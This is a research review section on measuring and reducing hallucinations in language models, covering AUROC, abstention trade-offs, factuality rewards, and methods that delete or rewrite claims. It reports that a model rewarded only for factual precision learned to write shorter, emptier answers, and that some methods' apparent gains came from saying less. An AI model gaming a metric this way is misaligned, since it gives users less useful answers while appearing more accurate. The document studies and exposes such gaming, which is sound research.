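Suppose a system gives 100 answers. Fifty have a confidence score of 0.9, and 45 of those are correct. The other fifty have a score of 0.6, and 30 of those are correct. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but to reduce the wrong answers from 25 to 5, the operator must withhold every answer with a score of 0.6, which loses 30 of the 75 correct answers. Recalibration can't separate those 30 correct answers from the 20 wrong ones, because they all have the same score. The scores have an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

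*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a similar system with finer scores. The system is well calibrated and starts with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing errors to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss would still be about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only with an AUROC of at least 0.95. In the studies the paper reviews, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions.

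Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may not contain enough information to separate true answers from false ones much better than they do now. The main counterargument is that models may represent truth internally and that better probes could find it. They doubt this because existing probes often fail on unfamiliar material. Their argument concerns models without search tools. In a retrieval system, a checker can also compare an answer with the passages, which could help it tell true answers from false ones when the passages are good.

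One proposal is that uncertain models should express doubt instead of abstaining, with a hallucination defined as an error stated with confidence. Under this definition, a wrong answer such as "He may have been 27" would not count as a hallucination. This keeps tentative answers that might be useful, but the hallucination rate can fall without any answer becoming better supported. For methods that aim to reduce errors, the same proposal recommends showing that a method gives more correct answers at the same error rate.

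### Shorter answers with fewer claims

Long answers can improve on some metrics simply by becoming shorter. A response with one claim, which is correct, has the same factual precision as a response with 50 correct claims, and it is much easier to write. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model rewarded only for factual precision learned to write much shorter and less detailed responses. They therefore used the reward

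F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μB

where T is the number of claims in the response and F is the number supported by web search results. B is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm rewards detail, and B discourages irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

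On average across six test sets, the full reward lowered the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported claims by 23%. Shorter answers can't explain both improvements.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the original result. In their version, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the average number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used only a tenth of the original training steps, so their result is weak evidence against the full method.

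They also retrained four other methods for improving factual accuracy and tested all five on the same model without passages. None was clearly better than the original model overall, and some apparent gains came from saying less:

- FLAME raised precision on SimpleQA from 18.1% to 21.5%. However, it also abstained more often (85.1% of questions against 81.2%), and its correct answers fell from 3.4% to 3.2% of all questions.
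- A method trained on short reference answers had the highest factual precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the original model. Its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, while the original model's contained 12.0.

Measured precision can depend heavily on how empty responses are scored. On a set of general instructions, the method trained on short answers had a precision of 10.1% because responses without claims scored zero. Excluding those responses would have raised its precision to 78.1%. Amatya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside precision.

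### Deleting, replacing or rewriting flagged claims

A system can also remove unsupported claims after it has written an answer. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on 916 answers from *RAGTruth* that a detector had flagged. Their checker rejected 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in these answers. One version deleted every rejected claim, another tried to replace each one with text from the source, and the third asked a language model to rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system tried any remaining option and deleted the claim if none worked.

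| | Claims kept (%) | Answers with unsupported content, according to Qwen / Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 100 | 94 / 91 |
| Delete | 62.0 | 54 / 65 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6 | 62 / 69 |
| Rewrite | 79.3 | 65 / 71 |

Deletion reduced unsupported content the most but also kept the fewest claims. Part of its advantage comes from counting errors per answer. If an answer has eight claims and each has an independent 20% chance of being unsupported, 83% of such answers contain at least one unsupported claim. Deleting three claims at random lowers this to 67%. The experiment did not include random deletion, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right claims to delete.

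Rewriting a claim instead of deleting it can save the supported part. In the example of the woman whose arrest date was missing from the source, deletion also removed the prison term, which the source supported. The rewrite kept it: "She could face 15 years in prison."

The system sometimes replaced a claim with text that meant something different. For a restaurant review, it replaced a claim about the ambience with a sentence about a "scattered and overwhelming" menu. The count of claims kept includes such replacements, so it doesn't measure how useful the edited answer is.

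The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that human annotators had marked as free of unsupported content. Deletion left an average of 74.6% of the text in these answers. Some edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the checker's high false alarm rate suggests that many removed supported text.

### What the main studies measured

Whether a study can show better grounding depends on what it measured. The table compares the main methods that use labels or rewards to steer a model.

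| Study | Source of the label or reward | Where it acts | Passages supplied | Main outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues, control tokens | Word list, word overlap and entailment model | Input, before the reply | Yes, chosen by a person | Support and relevance |
| Gabburo and colleagues, confidence tokens | Answer ranker | Candidate sentences and start of the answer | Yes | Correctness |
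| Asai and colleagues, Self-RAG | GPT-4 labels, copied by a critic model | After each sentence, to rank candidates | Yes | Correctness and citation support |
| Huang and colleagues, ConfQA | Comparison of the model's answers with reference answers | Training examples and prompt | No, unless the model abstains and ConfRAG searches | Correctness |
| Wei and colleagues, TruthRL | Judge with reference answers | Reward during training | Tested with and without | Correctness |
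| Zhang and colleagues, CalibraRL | Reference answers and token probabilities | Reward during training | Yes | Correctness |

Only two of these studies, the one on control tokens and Self-RAG, directly measured whether the evidence supported the answers. Part of the gain could come from copying more of the evidence in the control-token study and from writing shorter answers in Self-RAG.

Raters judged an answer to every question when Gabburo and colleagues tested confidence tokens, so more abstention doesn't explain the gain. Better phrasing or better use of memory could explain it.

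A better test of grounding would give two systems the same passages, compare them at equal coverage, and count the correct answers that the passages support. Repeating the test without the passage that contains the answer would show how much each system relies on its memory, since a system restricted to the passages should then abstain. Asai and colleagues came close to such a test when they checked whether the retrieved passages contained Self-RAG's correct answers.
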